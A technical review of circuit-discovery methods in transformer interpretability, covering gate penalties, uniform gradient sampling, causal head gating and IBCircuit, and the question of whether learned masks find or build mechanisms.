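Schulz and colleagues saw all the gates close when the penalty was 1000/k or more, where k is the number of gates. At a penalty of 1000/k, letting through an average of only 0.007 nats per gated number adds 7 to the loss, while guessing evenly among the 1,000 classes in the image dataset gives a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. Letting through any useful amount of information is therefore likely to add more to the loss than it removes, so closing every gate is close to the best solution of the problem as posed and needn't be a failure of the optimiser.

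Gates can also close when they shouldn't. If one head passes a signal to another, the signal reaches the output scaled by g₁·g₂. Suppose the benefit is B·g₁·g₂. Its slope is then B·g₂ with respect to g₁ and B·g₁ with respect to g₂. Once both gates are at 0.02, each slope is only 2% of what it would be with the other gate fully open, so reopening either gate alone brings little benefit.

Whether the pair can recover depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty has a constant slope λ, which exceeds B·g once the gates are close enough to zero, so the pair stays closed no matter how large B is. The slope of the information cost is about 3g near zero, so it shrinks at the same rate as the slope of the benefit, and the pair reopens whenever B is more than 3λ (ignoring the noise). The flat bottom of the information cost therefore helps the pair reopen, although it also makes it harder for useless gates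 to reach zero.

This is a good reason to start with the gates open or mostly open. Li and Janson start every logit at 1. They avoid random starting values because these gave worse circuits, which stayed too close to the initial random pattern.

### Gates that stop halfway

When a trained gate ends at 0.6, the loss is often lowest at that value, though the gate can also be still short of its final value. Li and Janson warn that when gates are trained directly under an L1 or L2 penalty (L2 sums the squared gates), each edge tends to settle at its best magnitude instead of being fully kept or removed.

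The two identical heads show how badly this can turn out. With r = 0 and an L1 penalty of 0.25 per gate, the losses are:

| Gates | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 |
| One open | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Both open | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Both at 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The best circuit has one head, but two gates at 0.65 give a lower loss than any on/off choice, so minimising the loss does not push them to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 then keeps both heads, and a threshold of 0.7 removes both and destroys the behaviour. No threshold keeps only one head, because the two gates are equal.

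The information cost makes an equal split even more attractive, as the earlier comparison of penalties showed. But that comparison left out what the noise does to the task. A closed noise gate still sends noise to the later layer, which adds it to the signal from the open head:

| Gates on the two copies | Information cost (nats) | Signal variance ÷ noise variance in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.0 |
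| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.99 | 10.9 |

With one copy closed, the noise is about as strong as the signal, and opening the other copy further doesn't help. Two gates at 0.7 incur less than half the penalty and give a signal ten times cleaner. Noise gates will therefore tend to leave both copies partly open, even when the penalty doesn't favour this. This helps show that both heads carry the signal, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a minimal circuit.

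### Which of two copies survives

If two heads are interchangeable for the task, which one training keeps depends on the penalty, the optimiser and chance.

With the information cost, the two gates tend to become equal. The cost rises increasingly steeply as a gate opens, so lowering the larger gate and raising the smaller one by the same amount always reduces the total cost. Different random seeds should therefore produce roughly the same pair of half-open gates.

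An L1 penalty has no such effect, because the task loss and the penalty both depend only on the sum of the two gates. If the experimenter trains the gates directly and clips them to [0, 1], both have the same gradient, so any initial gap between them stays constant until one reaches 0 or 1.

With sigmoid gates, a small gap between two heads' gates can grow during training. If the logits start at 5.0 and 4.9, the gates start at 0.9933 and 0.9926, a difference of less than 0.001. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the slightly lower gate leaves the saturated region first and then closes faster. By the time the gates sum to 1, they are 0.82 and 0.18. Adam largely removes this effect because it moves both logits at about the same speed. The gap in logits stays near 0.1, so the gates are about 0.51 and 0.49 when they sum to 1. The same heads, data and penalty can therefore give either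 a clear choice or a near tie, depending on the optimiser.

Some penalties are designed to break the tie between two copies of a component. Li and Janson penalize an edge more, by up to about half of the basic penalty, if the components it connects have few other edges left in the circuit. If one copy loses a few edges by chance, the penalty on its remaining edges rises, and training tends to remove them and keep the other copy. The resulting circuits have fewer components for the same number of edges, but the removed copy may have contributed half of the pair's combined effect in the original model.

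### Averaging over the whole range

The trouble with half-open gates comes from asking how the loss changes at the gate's current setting, when the real question is whether to keep the component or remove it. Li and Janson's *uniform gradient sampling* answers the second question with slopes. It relies on a fact from basic calculus: the average slope of a function between 0 and 1 equals the difference between its values at the two ends. So if u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1,

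average over u of (slope of the loss at g = u) = loss with the gate open − loss with it closed

For head 1 with r = 1, the slopes are:

| Gate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the task loss | −1.24 | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.77 |

The averaged slope exactly equals the change from full ablation. With a penalty of 0.5, a step function with a borrowed slope flips back and forth, but using the averaged slope correctly keeps the head, because that slope is 0.77, which is more than the penalty.

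What training adjusts is no longer a gate value but a probability θ that the edge belongs in the circuit. The goal is to minimise the average loss over circuits drawn with these probabilities. If the other probabilities stay fixed, this average is

θ·(loss with the edge) + (1 − θ)·(loss without it)

which is a straight line in θ. Its lowest point is at 0 or 1, so an edge has no best intermediate magnitude to settle at.

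At a penalty of 0.25, the probabilities for both copies of head 1 first rise from 0.73 towards about 0.95, where both slopes are zero. But this balance is unstable. If one copy is at 0.96 and the other at 0.95, the first keeps rising and the second falls, because each copy is less useful the more often the other is present. Training ends with one copy kept and the other removed, which is the best circuit, and the random draws determine which copy is kept.

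### The algorithm

Li and Janson estimate these slopes by giving a random minority of edges uniform gates in the same run, which yields all of those edges' slopes at once. They found that drawing whole circuits and comparing the losses of those with and without a given edge gives poor estimates, because most of the variation in the loss comes from the other edges. Giving each edge a separate run with a uniform gate would remove most of this noise but would take too long, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by their count.

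For each edge and each run, the algorithm draws one random number U between 0 and 1 and sets the gate to

g = min(1, max(0, (θ − U)/w + ½)), with w = θ(1 − θ)

The gate is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with probability w, fully open with probability θ − w/2, and fully closed otherwise. At the starting value of θ = 0.73, an edge is open in 63% of runs, closed in 17%, and partly open in 20%. For example, a draw of U = 0.70 gives a gate of about 0.66.

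One update then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 60 runs, usually made up of 5 different prompts with 12 separate draws of the gates for each.
2. Close any edge that no longer lies on an open path from the model's input to its output.
3. Run the gated model and compute the KL divergence from the full model's output.
4. For each edge, average the slopes from only those runs in which its gate was strictly between 0 and 1. An edge with no such run gets no task signal in this batch.
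5. Add the slope of the penalty and update the logit of θ with Adam, at a learning rate between 0.01 and 0.15.

Partial gates are most common for undecided edges, occurring in 25% of runs when θ is 0.5 and only 1% when θ is 0.99. More partial draws make an edge's own slope less noisy, but they also disturb the estimates for every other edge. Li and Janson derive the form of w from this trade-off under simplifying assumptions. They also tried accounting for differences in slope noise between edges, but this didn't improve the results.

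If the method also learns the replacement constants, it updates each constant only through fully closed edges. With a half-open gate, gradient descent would move the constant toward the value that works best when mixed with the real activation, which generally differs from the value that works best alone.

The method's main approximation comes from edges disturbing one another, and redundant components make it worse. If the copy of head 1 is fully open half the time and closed otherwise, removing head 1 has an average effect of 0.85. If the copy's gate is always drawn uniformly instead, the estimate is 0.72, because a half-open copy can compensate for head 1 more than the average of an open and a closed copy. The real bias is smaller because the copy would have a partial gate in at most a quarter of the runs.

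### How well it works

Uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges for the task of choosing the right name, using counterfactual replacements. The circuit's output was 0.220 nats from the full model's. Li and Janson compared the method with ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose ablation raises the loss by less than a set amount. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality had about twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also beat hard concrete gates and attribution patching at every circuit size on both tasks tried, with four kinds of replacement. It takes one to two hours on a single GPU, about the same as ACDC.

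In Li and Janson's tests of their own method, almost all the trained logits ended up far from zero, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. With hard concrete gates, many logits were still around zero after 10,000 batches. This difference supports their explanation of why their method works. They suggest that hard concrete gates work as well as they do because they also take slopes at random partial settings, and so roughly approximate the average over the whole range. On this view, the L0 penalty that originally motivated hard concrete gates matters less. But these gates don't sample the settings evenly, so the average slope doesn't equal the effect of removal, even for a single gate.

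Even when one run's gates end up clearly open or closed, another run may keep different components. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small transformers trained for tasks such as copying and sorting, using edge gates based on Li and Janson's. They pruned each of 21 models several times with different penalties and kept the runs that matched the original model's predictions on more than 90% of inputs. For 17 models, every such run gave a graph that contained the published one or was contained in it. For 10 models, every run led to the same program, a short symbolic description of the algorithm.

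That is much more consistent than the GPT-2 circuits of Bhaskar and colleagues, where runs disagreed on many edges. But those runs differed in their random starting points, whereas Huang and colleagues varied the penalty. They also used models with at most four layers, trained on a single task, which probably leaves less room for interchangeable heads.

Different graphs can also implement the same algorithm. When Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to find the most frequent token in a sequence, pruning produced seven different graphs but only one program. The seeds changed the models rather than the gates, so the graphs may differ because each model performs the computation in a different place. Still, if two runs on the same model keep different heads, it is worth checking whether those heads do the same job before concluding that one run went wrong.

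## Telling helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads apart

A gate can end training near 1 because the head helps the model, or because the gate started near 1 and nothing pushed it down, as with head 2 in the toy layer. A penalty on open gates closes head 2's gate, but then a closed gate can belong either to a head that was hurting the model or to one that did nothing.

Causal head gating, a method from Nam and colleagues, trains the gates twice, once with a penalty that pushes them open and once with a penalty that pushes them closed. The gate on a helpful head stays open even under the closing penalty, and the gate on a harmful head stays closed even under the opening penalty. The gate on an irrelevant head moves whichever way the penalty pushes it.

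### Two fits from one starting point

The gates multiply each head's output, so a closed gate puts zero in its place. The loss is

loss = −ln P(correct text) − λ·Σ clip(a)

where a is a gate's logit and "clip" limits it to a fixed range. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, adapt the method and give this range as −4 to 4, which corresponds to gates between 0.018 and 0.982. Training has three stages:

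1. Fit the gates with λ = 0, so that only the task moves them.
2. Continue from there with λ above zero, which nudges every gate open. The resulting gates are G⁺.
3. Go back to the result of stage 1 and continue with λ below zero, which nudges every gate closed. The resulting gates are G⁻.

Both penalised fits start from the same gates, so any difference between G⁺ and G⁻ should come from the penalty rather than from the two runs converging on different circuits.

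This penalty acts on the logit, unlike an L1 penalty on a sigmoid gate, so its gradient with respect to the logit has constant magnitude λ inside the clipping range and is zero outside it. Nam and colleagues say they clip the logits to keep the task term dominant.

The paper defines three roles from the two fits. A *facilitating* head has a high gate in both, and its score is G⁻. An *interfering* head has a low gate in both, and its score is 1 − G⁺. An *irrelevant* head has a high gate in G⁺ and a low gate in G⁻. The paper gives two different formulas for its score, G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) in the table of roles and G⁻ × (1 − G⁺) in the text.

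The toy layer shows which one is right. Give it a head 3 that adds 1 to the score for "John", and use a λ of 0.02 in one direction and then the other. If stage 1 has opened head 1's gate and closed head 3's, the fits end up here (with gates at the edge of the clipped range entered as 0.98 or 0.02):

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance, table's formula | Irrelevance, text's formula |
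|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds 3 to Mary) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 (adds 0.5 to both) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 3 (adds 1 to John) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The table's formula picks out head 2, as the definition requires, but the text's formula gives it the lowest score of the three heads. A head would score high on the text's formula only if its gate stayed shut when nudged open and stayed open when nudged shut. The published results must come from the table's version, since they class most heads as irrelevant on two of the three tasks.

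Later users have mixed up the labels. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, look for the heads behind confident wrong answers. They first describe the roles as above, but then label a head "interfering" if its gate is closed in the closing fit and open in the opening one, which is the pattern of an irrelevant head. The documentation of a software package, *nam causal head gating*, contains the same swap. When Ren and colleagues removed the heads with this label from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from about 0.60 to 0.43, although it should have risen if the heads were harmful and stayed the same if they were irrelevant. They usually fit the gates on fewer than 50 examples, so a likely reason for the drop is that some of these heads were needed only for questions outside that sample.

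Stage 1 makes the two fits comparable, but it also affects how heads are labelled, because the task's pull on a sigmoid gate fades near 0 and 1 while this penalty's pull doesn't. Head 3 is harmful, and in the opening fit its gate settles at 0.11 if stage 1 leaves it below about 0.94. If the gate starts above that, the penalty keeps it open, and the head is mislabelled as irrelevant. When the penalty's strength, λ, is more than about 0.07, this happens wherever the gate starts.

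### Roles in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues fitted gates on four models from Meta's Llama 3 family: an 8-billion-parameter model, a 3-billion one, an instruction-tuned version of the latter and a 1-billion one. They used three datasets, which cover syntax, commonsense questions and worked solutions to maths problems, and repeated every fit with 10 random seeds. Counting a head when its score is at least 0.5, they found:

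| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

(The last column is what remains after the other two. It contains the interfering heads and any with no clear role, so roughly a tenth is the most that could be interfering in a typical fit.)

They suggest that small, redundant circuits are enough for syntax and commonsense, while mathematics needs more of the model because solutions take many steps. That is plausible, but the loss may exaggerate the difference. As printed, it sums over every token of the correct text, so a long worked solution affects the gates more than a one-word answer does, while the penalty stays the same. The gate on a head with a tiny benefit per token could then stay open for mathematics and close for syntax. Nguyen and colleagues address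 this by scaling λ to the size of the task loss.

The distributions of scores looked much the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.992 across 54 comparisons and a lowest of 0.949. The models have different numbers of heads, so these correlations can't come from pairing individual heads, and they don't show that the same heads have the same function in each model.

Two checks tested whether the scores predict what the heads do. In the first, Nam and colleagues sorted the heads by each score in turn. Starting from the G⁺ gates, they went through the heads in sorted order, set their gates to 0 and to 1, and compared the log-probability of the correct text. Ablating the top facilitating heads lowered it, ablating irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and ablating interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left. This is good evidence that the labels are right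 for the gated model. But the gates of the other interfering heads are already closed in G⁺, so the check doesn't show that removing a single interfering head from the intact model would help.

The second check compared the scores with *causal mediation analysis*, which requires a hypothesis and a pair of matched prompts. As in causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts a prompt, for instance by shuffling the answers in a list of worked examples, then restores the original activations, here one head at a time. Nam and colleagues did this in the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model for six word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating from English to French, and for a task involving abstract patterns like ABA and ABB. The heads that mediation analysis identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest on both sets of tasks.

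For this comparison they took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head may belong to one sufficient circuit and not to another. A researcher who runs the method only once should therefore expect less agreement with mediation analysis. They also don't expect mediation analysis to find every head that the gates score highly, because it restores one head at a time and misses many that matter. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) found that patching a single head often didn't change the model's answer because other heads compensated, so it trained a mask over all the heads together.

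### Whether a head has a role at all

A head's label often changes from seed to seed. Over all the tasks, 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of the 10 seeds, but few did so in all 10. The scores therefore don't show that a particular head helps with syntax or interferes with it.

Two hypothetical extremes help gauge how unstable head roles are across seeds. If every head had a fixed role, the same share of heads would facilitate in any single fit, in at least one seed, and in every seed. If roles were random in each seed, almost every head would facilitate at least once and almost none would do so every time.

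| Task | Facilitating in a typical fit | In all 10 seeds (range over models) | In at least one seed | At least one, if roles were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 95% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 96% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 99.9% |

The results fall in between, though for syntax they are much closer to random. Mathematics is the only task where a sizeable core of heads facilitates in every seed. The interfering label is even less stable. At most 1.3% of heads interfered in every seed for any model and task, though up to 59% did in at least one.

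Some heads were facilitating in one seed and interfering in another. In the 1-billion-parameter model on syntax, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one seed and 57.2% were interfering in at least one seed. Those figures add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of the heads must have received both labels.

Nam and colleagues reply that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. They argue that the model contains many overlapping circuits that can each do the task, and that each fit finds one of them. Redundancy explains part of this, since training may keep either of two interchangeable heads, making the other look irrelevant. Redundancy alone doesn't explain how a head can switch from helping to hurting, but interactions between heads can. Suppose a head marks the name "John" so that a later head will avoid copying it, and its output also slightly raises John's own score. The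 marking helps when the later head's gate is open, but if that gate is closed, the first head does harm because its only remaining effect is to raise John's score.

A gate stuck at the wrong end of its sigmoid would also produce different labels from different seeds, even if heads did not interact. To test which explanation is right, one could take two fits that disagree about a head and switch that head on and off within each. If its effect has opposite signs in the two fits, the interaction explanation is right. The ordered ablation is fairly close to this test, because it switches heads within the fit that labelled them, and the effects are in the direction expected from the labels. This favours the interaction explanation for the highest-scoring heads, but the labels of borderline heads could still be due to chance.

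One fit supports the claim that a head helps in the circuit found by that fit. To claim that the head helps with the task in general, a researcher needs to run several fits and report how often the head received the same label. Nam and colleagues warn that several fits may be necessary.

Nguyen and colleagues report much steadier roles. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and looked for the components that determine whether a model answers a question or says it doesn't know. They put gates on MLP blocks as well as heads. About 80% of the fitted gate values were below 0.1 or above 0.9. When they doubled the number of candidates in three of the models, they found one more component in one model and none in the other two.

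Some of this stability comes from the design. The study trained gates only on the 72 to 87 components per model that had passed a screening test, and a component kept its role only if at least 8 of 10 seeds agreed. All the others counted as irrelevant, so "irrelevant" here covers components whose role varied across seeds as well as those with no effect.

The loss probably helped too. Nguyen and colleagues train on a *margin*, the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer minus the highest score among tokens that would begin an admission of ignorance. In the toy layer, the first copy of head 1 lowers the negative log-probability by 1.50 and a second copy lowers it by only 0.19, so training can remove either copy with little increase in loss, and which one it removes may vary by seed. A margin between the two names would grow by 3 with each copy, so training would favor keeping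 each copy equally strongly, in every seed.

### What "interfering" may really mean

A head is labelled interfering if shrinking its output towards zero makes the correct text more likely. This can happen even if the head doesn't misread the input. Suppose head 3 adds 1 to the score for "John" on every sentence. In a dataset where "Mary" is usually right, closing the head's gate lowers the loss, so the head counts as interfering. If the gate replaced the head's output with its mean instead of zero, the head would count as irrelevant, because its only effect is a constant bias towards "John", which the mean preserves.

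Layer normalisation offers another way for zero to look helpful. In the earlier example, removing one component's contribution made everything else in the stream 15% stronger. If the model already favours Mary by 1.5, a 15% boost raises her lead to about 1.73 and cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.16. A head with no bearing on the names could earn the interfering label just by taking up room. (Zero can also spoof, as it does in ordinary ablation, and there is no guarantee that a spoofed signal always points away from the right answer.)

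Nam and colleagues don't report a fit with another replacement, so it's hard to say how many heads count as interfering only because their outputs were replaced with zero. Replacing those outputs with their means instead would show whether the correct text still becomes more likely. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) runs a similar test on heads that push a model towards repeating a name it has already used. The paper selects heads whose replacement helps the right name, then replaces each one's output at the last token with its average over a separate group of prompts. The right name still became more likely relative to the repeated one at all four points where the paper ran the test. Replacing an output with its mean preserves the head's constant bias, so the harm must have come from how those heads responded to the particular prompt.

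Whether a component counts as "harmful" also depends on the goal in the loss, which may not match the name a researcher gives the component's role. Nguyen and colleagues reward a high margin on answerable questions and a low one on unanswerable questions. They call a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed under the opening penalty. They point out that a component could get this label even if it pushes towards answering both kinds of question. For example, it could add 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, and be labelled abstention-promoting because its push is stronger on the unanswerable ones.

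The components labelled "commitment-promoting" also behaved unexpectedly. Removing them should make a model answer less often, but on average it switched 31.7% of all test cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. The model could no longer tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This doesn't fit the label, but it does fit the loss, which keeps these components open because they separate the two groups of questions.

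Ren and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when looking for heads that facilitate confident mistakes. They fitted gates on questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with high confidence, using the model's own wrong answers as the target. Removing all the heads they found cut accuracy on MMLU to 0.20, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The heads that produce confident mistakes evidently contribute a lot to correct answers too. The researchers' final method removes only 6 to 8 heads, chosen by the strength of their scores, and leaves accuracy about the same.

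A researcher can also reverse the goal instead of the penalty. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* trains one mask to make a model more likely to report a change to its activations and another to make it less likely, and each search selects its own set of heads. This shows the direction of the selected heads' effect without having to interpret a closed gate, but it finds only the heads that are most useful for each goal and doesn't classify the rest.

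### Separating two ways of picking up a task

A facilitating head may contribute to any part of a task. For example, to give the antonym of a word after seeing ten examples, a model must infer from them that it should give antonyms, then find the right one. Ordinary causal head gating finds the heads for both steps without distinguishing between them.

Nam and colleagues separate the steps with a *contrastive* version. They write each task in two formats, one with ten examples and one with a written instruction, and train a single set of gates to keep the model good at one format while making it bad at the other:

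loss = loss on the format to keep − loss on the format to forget

The gates are trained on five of the six word tasks and tested on the sixth, so they can't succeed just by closing the heads that store knowledge of, say, French. They have to interfere with how the model learns what the task is.

On the held-out task, accuracy in the forgotten format fell to about zero. This was the easier half, because the loss keeps falling as the right answer becomes less likely, with no lower limit. The results for the format to keep are more informative, and they were mixed. Accuracy with examples held up on four of the six tasks, and accuracy with instructions on three. Only English to French and present to past tense held up in both directions.

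Turning singular nouns into plurals is the clearest weak case:

| Gates | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Keep examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The gates that disabled the model's ability to follow instructions barely affected its ability to learn a task from examples, but those that disabled learning from examples also removed most of its ability to follow instructions. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two abilities may rely on separable heads, but that the degree of separation depends on the task, perhaps because some heads both recognise a task and carry it out. Some overlap between the circuits is also to be expected because each instruction prompt contained one worked example.

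In the contrastive loss as printed, both terms contain the same penalty with the same λ, so the penalty cancels when they are subtracted, and nothing pushes the gates of irrelevant heads open or closed. The accuracies don't depend on this, since they come from running the gated model. But if the code follows the formula, an open gate doesn't show whether a head is helpful or irrelevant, which the two-sided penalty was meant to settle, and the trained gates can't serve as a list of the heads each format needs.

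## Whether noise gates find the components a model uses

The first use of noise gates in a transformer was to score words rather than heads. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) put a gate on every number in the output of one BERT layer and fitted the gates separately to each text, using the training settings of Schulz and colleagues. A token's score is the sum of the information penalties at its position.

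To test the scores, they deleted the top 11% of tokens, ran the original model without gates, and measured how far the probability of the target class fell:

| Dataset | Noise gates | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Entailment (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
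| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

Noise gates picked out the most damaging tokens on every dataset except the news articles. Their real advantage is probably smaller than these results suggest, because memory limits held LIME to 100 altered copies of the text and integrated gradients to 10 steps. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on those copies. The gates also usually sat after layer 9, one of the best layers when Jiang and colleagues ran the same test on film reviews at every layer.

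If deleting a token changes the answer, the model was using that token, but a model may also use tokens it could do without. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* with a small network whose workings they knew. Given a list of digits and a query such as "8, 1", the network decides whether the list has more 8s than 1s. It is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting all the 8s and 1s. Yet an exhaustive search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer keeps a single 8. De Cao and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*.

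DiffMask trains a small network to predict each token's gate from the model's hidden states up to a chosen layer. A closed gate replaces the token with a learned vector. DiffMask can drop a token only if those states already show that the model doesn't need it. It keeps every digit when given only the digits' embeddings, but when it is also given the next layer, where the model has combined the digits with the query, it keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops the rest.

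De Cao and colleagues then tested several methods on this network's hidden states, taking equal weight on every 8 and 1 as the right answer. They scored each method by its Jensen–Shannon divergence from that answer, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69 nats. DiffMask scored 0.00, the noise gates of Schulz and colleagues 0.18, and exhaustive search 0.27. The test suits DiffMask, since De Cao and colleagues designed both. Still, the noise gates closed on some digits that the model had to count, as one would expect from any method that rewards closing gates as much as possible on one input at a time.

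### IBCircuit on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues applied noise gates to model components instead of words. Their method, IBCircuit, gives each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one gate for the whole dataset, so the gates can't overfit to a single text. This version leaves the MLP blocks ungated, so they always run normally. A separate version gates the edges between components. Each edge runs from the embeddings, a head or an MLP block to either a later MLP block or the query, key or value input of a later head. IBCircuit computes the noise's mean and variance from the current batch.

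After training, the k components with the largest gates form the circuit.

They tested IBCircuit on two tasks that other researchers had analysed by hand. In the first, the model must choose the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and the measure is the difference between the two names' logits. The second, *Greater-Than*, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the measure is the total probability of end years above 41 minus the total probability of the rest. They also report the KL divergence for both tasks.

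The baselines for heads were ACDC (which removes components one at a time), attribution patching, and subnetwork probing (the mask method of Cao and colleagues). The baselines for edges were ACDC and edge attribution patching.

| Test | Choosing the name | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the heads found by hand | Ahead of all three rivals | Behind ACDC |
| Task performance with few heads | Ahead | Behind ACDC |
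| Task performance with many heads | Behind above 90 heads, though the logit difference stays around 4 | Level with ACDC above 70 heads |
| Task performance with few edges | Ahead | Ahead |

The method seems to have trouble with Greater-Than specifically when choosing a small number of whole heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder because it has many acceptable answers instead of one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the edge version has the same training objective and beats ACDC on the same task. Even with very few edges, the edge version kept the probability difference above 50% and the KL divergence below 0.15.

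They also ran the edge version on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), keeping between 30,000 and 70,000 of its 2,235,025 edges, or about 1.3% to 3.1%. On the name task, they describe the result as comparable to edge attribution patching in one place and better than it in another. They may have meant "comparable" to refer to EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that they also ran. Either way, noise gates work at this size, but their advantage over a method that needs much less compute is modest at best.

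Other experiments changed one part of IBCircuit at a time. On Greater-Than, a version with hard concrete gates did better than the original only for circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, where every circuit's output was already far from the full model's. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the conclusion that follows it makes sense only if the result is as described here. Bian and colleagues credit the Gaussian noise for the difference, but they describe the variant as replacing the sigmoid, so the gate function could also be responsible.

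They also removed each term of the loss in turn and measured how well the gates recovered the hand-found heads on the name task. Recovery collapsed without the term that matches the full model's output. This is expected, because the average information cost is the same function for every head, so training on that cost alone does not favor any head over another. Recovery was only slightly worse without the information cost. Noise alone is apparently enough for training to open the gates on useful heads, and the ranking survives even if useless gates stay partly open.

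### Trained on noise, scored with corrupted prompts

Noise gates have the advantage that training them doesn't require a corrupted version of every prompt. But Bian and colleagues use corrupted prompts to score the circuits. They replace the activation of every head outside the circuit with one from a corrupted prompt, which has other names in the name task and a start year ending in "01" in Greater-Than. The final circuit is therefore scored with a kind of replacement that wasn't used in training.

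Training the gates with noise but scoring them with corrupted prompts can make them look worse than they are. For example, a head might pass only one piece of information to later layers, that the sentence follows the usual template. Noise destroys that information, so training keeps the head's gate open. The corrupted prompt follows the same template, so leaving the head out would not hurt the score, but the head still takes up one of the k places.

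A dropped head can also do more damage in scoring than in training. Suppose several heads carry the start year and training closes the gate on one of them. The noise hides that head's copy of the year, and the other heads compensate. Scoring instead replaces the head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, in which the war began in 1701. This conflicts with the other heads' information and favours end years that are too early. The effect might explain part of the shortfall on Greater-Than, especially if ACDC's search used the same corrupted prompts as the scoring, as it usually does. Scoring the same circuits with noise as well would show how much of the shortfall comes from using a different replacement in scoring than in training.

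The change also makes the successes more convincing. Heads that work only with Gaussian noise around them would fail when the noise is removed, but on the name task the chosen heads still did better than those that other methods chose.

### Finding a mechanism or building one

These scores measure how well the chosen components do the task when everything else is replaced. Training the gates may have found the part of the model that was already doing the task. But replacing the other components also changes the network, so training may instead have put together a mechanism that the intact model doesn't have.

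Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises the worry that learned masks may build a mechanism instead of finding one the model uses, citing earlier work in which masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. Those networks had never been trained, so the masks must have built the mechanism. For example, suppose a computation needs a connection of strength 0.5, and the network has 20 parallel connections with random strengths between −1 and 1. These have about a million subsets, and the strengths in at least one subset will nearly always add up to within 0.0001 of 0.5. A mask that removes the other connections leaves the right strength without training any weights.

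Drori tested whether something similar happens in trained models. He used the step-function masks from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on small language models whose weights are mostly zero, and set masked nodes to zero. In one task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Training the masks still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes.

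The circuits for sensible tasks weren't always faithful either. In one, a head that attended strongly to the name in the intact model attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were nearly inactive on every other token. In another, a node that responded to male names in the intact model responded to female names after pruning, with the opposite sign.

Masks on weights or neurons have much more freedom than gates on heads to create behavior the model didn't already have. Turning each of 144 heads on or off gives 2¹⁴⁴ possible settings. Suppose we assign 200 yes/no labels by coin flips. A given setting gets them all right with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the chance that any setting does is at most 2¹⁴⁴ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁶, or less than 1 in 10¹⁶. The 72 weight matrices that Cao and colleagues mask in BERT contain about 42 million weights, so the same calculation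 can't rule out a mask that fits random labels. IBCircuit's edge version is in between, with tens of thousands of gates for GPT-2 small, so its good results need more scrutiny than those of the head version.

This limit rules out memorising arbitrary labels, but not building a simple rule from existing parts. Drori's nonsense task requires only sorting ten names into two groups and connecting the groups to new words. The model could already do the sorting, so a few well-chosen heads might be enough for this task too.

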